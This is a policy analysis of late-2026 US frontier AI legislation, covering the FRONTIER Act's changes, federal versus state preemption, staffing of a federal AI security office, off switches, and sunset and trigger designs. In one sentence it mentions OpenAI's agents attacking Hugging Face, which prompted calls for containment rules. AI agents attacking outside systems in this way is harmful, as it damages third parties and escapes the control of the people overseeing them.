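On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. It also provides for an AI security office in the Commerce Department, assigned evaluators and corrective orders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

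Trahan had started from a very different position on the states. On 4 June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been among those preempted. The federal duties replacing them resembled California's and carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced these duties.

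Safety groups welcomed the duties and attacked the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, fearing that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose safety bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

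Trahan and Obernolte reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill replaced the three-year freeze with a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on people who use AI, on protecting children and on what state agencies buy. A state without a frontier safety law, such as Utah, apparently could not have passed one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the June draft, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

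| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on AI developers | Frozen for three years | No new duties in three areas | Stricter laws survive |
| Federal office | Testing centre under a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | New under secretary of commerce for AI security | Commerce Department office for AI security |
| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Obernolte | Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |

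The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It therefore covers unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act may not. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and federal courts would then review it. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI, with annual revenue of $70 billion, takes in about 19 times that much each day, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

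The July bill would bar federal officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter like the one about Fable, unless the government gave a different reason, such as espionage.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, wanted the bill to cover how developers contain their models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. Democrats then won the November elections, so Trahan needs fewer Republican votes in the House and may now go ahead without Obernolte.

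### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them require more. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days and did not require audits. A ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's annual audit. A floor would leave both in place and shorten California's deadline from 15 days to seven.

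The best argument for a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, is that frontier models are the same in every state. With a floor, which states can exceed, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say. Judging these models also takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information, which fifty state agencies would struggle to acquire. The technology industry has wanted a single set of rules for years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

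A ceiling is risky because Congress seldom updates its laws. If the federal standard proved too weak, states could not set stricter rules, even though they have done nearly all the legislating so far. A floor also protects the public if a federal regulator stops enforcing. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, accepts that federal rules may displace state ones but would reject a ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a floor, Broadband Breakfast reports.

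A federal floor needs a way to decide which state laws are stricter, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. New York will require reports within 72 hours but covers few kinds of incident. A federal law might allow 15 days and cover many more kinds. Neither is stricter overall, and a company could spend years in court arguing that New York's law is weaker. Congress could avoid most such disputes by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws, so that the shorter deadline and the wider definition would both apply. It could also let a developer satisfy every government with one report, which would remove much of the burden of complying with several laws.

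The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. A court may have to settle that dispute before Congress legislates.

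### What the federal office would need

An office for AI security would need enough experts to test several companies' models at once. The June draft would have given the existing testing centre a firm legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026), an online digest. That is ten times the centre's present budget and somewhat more than its British counterpart receives. If each technical expert cost $500,000 a year including overheads, it would pay for 200 experts and leave nothing for computing power.

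The ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. Congress has made exceptions before, such as letting the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. A levy on developers could cover higher pay for AI examiners. The whole $100 million would be about 0.14 per cent of OpenAI's revenue if that is $70 billion a year.

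The government could also borrow experts. The BRIDGE AI Act, a Republican bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would start a pilot program at the cybersecurity agency CISA to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. INPO borrowed inspectors from nuclear utilities, which seldom competed with each other. But an engineer on loan from Google would have a conflict of interest when inspecting either Google or a competitor such as OpenAI, so borrowed staff would be more useful for designing tests than for judging companies.

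Independence is the hardest thing to secure. The June draft would have had the commerce secretary appoint the testing centre's director. An under secretary ranks higher than a director, but a president can dismiss one just as easily, and the administration fired the centre's director within days in April 2026. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not shown that this happened, but a safety office in his department would face the same suspicion whenever it approved a model.

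Congress can no longer rely on laws that stop a president from dismissing a regulator. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2025 it let the president remove members of two boards while their lawsuits continued. Other safeguards may last longer. A levy would make the office less dependent on annual budgets, and Congress could require the office to publish its findings. The office's experts could keep the ordinary job protection of civil servants.

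### Sorting the first steps

A government can compare possible steps by what they cost, how easily it can reverse them and how much later steps depend on them.

| Step | Cost | If it proves to be a mistake | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and a register of models | Low | Congress can repeal it and lose little | Warnings, audits, better standards |
| A federal testing office | About $100 million a year | Easy to close, slow to rebuild | Judging whether a particular model is dangerous |
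| Monitoring of training runs and a working off switch | Moderate | Easy to relax | Complete incident reports, quick shutdowns |
| Audits by assigned auditors | Moderate | Easy to relax | Enforcing standards |
| A power to stop a model, subject to a judge | Low until someone uses it | A model can return within days | Protection when other steps fail |
| Standards for dangerous capabilities | Possibly high | Harder to undo once companies have built around them | Consistent reviews and licences |
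| A wait before new models do AI research | High for leading companies | Congress can end it but cannot restore a lost lead | Time for testing |
| A halt to frontier development | Very high | The same, on a larger scale | More time, if foreign developers stop too |

Reports, monitoring and the testing office should come first, because nearly everything else depends on them and mistakes in them would do little harm. The testing office takes longest to build, so each month of delay in hiring postpones the later steps.

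The government should get the power to stop a model at the same time, even though officials will use it better once they have good reports and testers. If the government lacks that power in an emergency, it may not get another chance to act.

Standards for dangerous capabilities can wait until companies have filed comparable reports for about a year. A legislated waiting period should also come after the monitoring rules, because without them nobody could check whether a company had used its new model for research before the period ended.

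Several governments can start without a federal statute. New York, Illinois and the European Union have already passed laws they can use, and the White House could publish the parts of its testing framework that don't need to be secret. Britain could give its testing institute, which already has the staff, a legal right to examine models. Only Congress can create a federal duty to report, a levy on developers, or a power to stop a model still in training.

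### Sunsets, triggers and reviews

A sunset date ends a law automatically unless legislators renew it. It forces them to look at the evidence, which made the early rule worthwhile in the example with invented figures. But it also favors whoever benefits when Congress does nothing. For example, a 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking antitrust suits, and Roll Call reports that disputes over the agency CISA have helped hold up its long-term renewal. A frontier safety law could lapse in the same way even if every expert still thought it necessary.

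The sunset in the June draft applied to the freeze on state laws. That was sensible, because states would regain their power if Congress did nothing. A sunset on the companies' duties would reward companies for obstructing renewal. Congress could reduce that incentive by keeping a duty in force until the agency replaced it with a better one.

A capability trigger imposes a duty once a model can do something specific. For example, Congress could decide now that a 60-day wait will begin once AI does half of a company's research. Companies would know what to expect, and the rule would burden no one if AI never got that far. Agreement may also be easier before anyone knows which company will be affected first. The weakness is that companies could skew the measurement. Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and a company that wanted to avoid a trigger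 could choose a method that gives a lower estimate. An outside evaluator should therefore do the measuring, and a simple limit on computing power could act as a backstop.

A scheduled review leaves a law in force but requires someone to report regularly on whether it needs changing. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions in Senate Bill 53. Reviews are easy to ignore unless they have consequences. Congress could let the federal office adjust technical thresholds after each review, within limits set in the statute, and require a vote in Congress only for larger changes.

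The Sanders-Casar pause has a trigger too, since it lasts until a federal agency exists. But an agency may open before it can do its job. A better trigger would require the agency to show, for example, that it has tested every leading developer's newest model and can get a shutdown order obeyed within a day.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Members of both parties are more confident of adding limits on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill, which the leaders of both parties in the House support.

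Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Much of the anger is about data centres' effect on electricity bills and water, so this does not amount to support for any particular safety law.

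The Democrats' majorities are too small to pass a law over the president's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That is 290 votes in the House, about 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, about 11 more than they have. Obernolte's support therefore matters to Trahan, even though she could pass her bill in the House without him.

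Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would reduce their authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to write bills and help Congress respond to incidents, but it has no formal power over legislation.

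State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and frontier safety bills were already pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. A state that wants its law to survive has to pass it without knowing whether Congress will set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If several more states legislate in the spring of 2027, companies will have more reason to accept a federal law, and members of Congress from those states will have more reason to insist on a floor.
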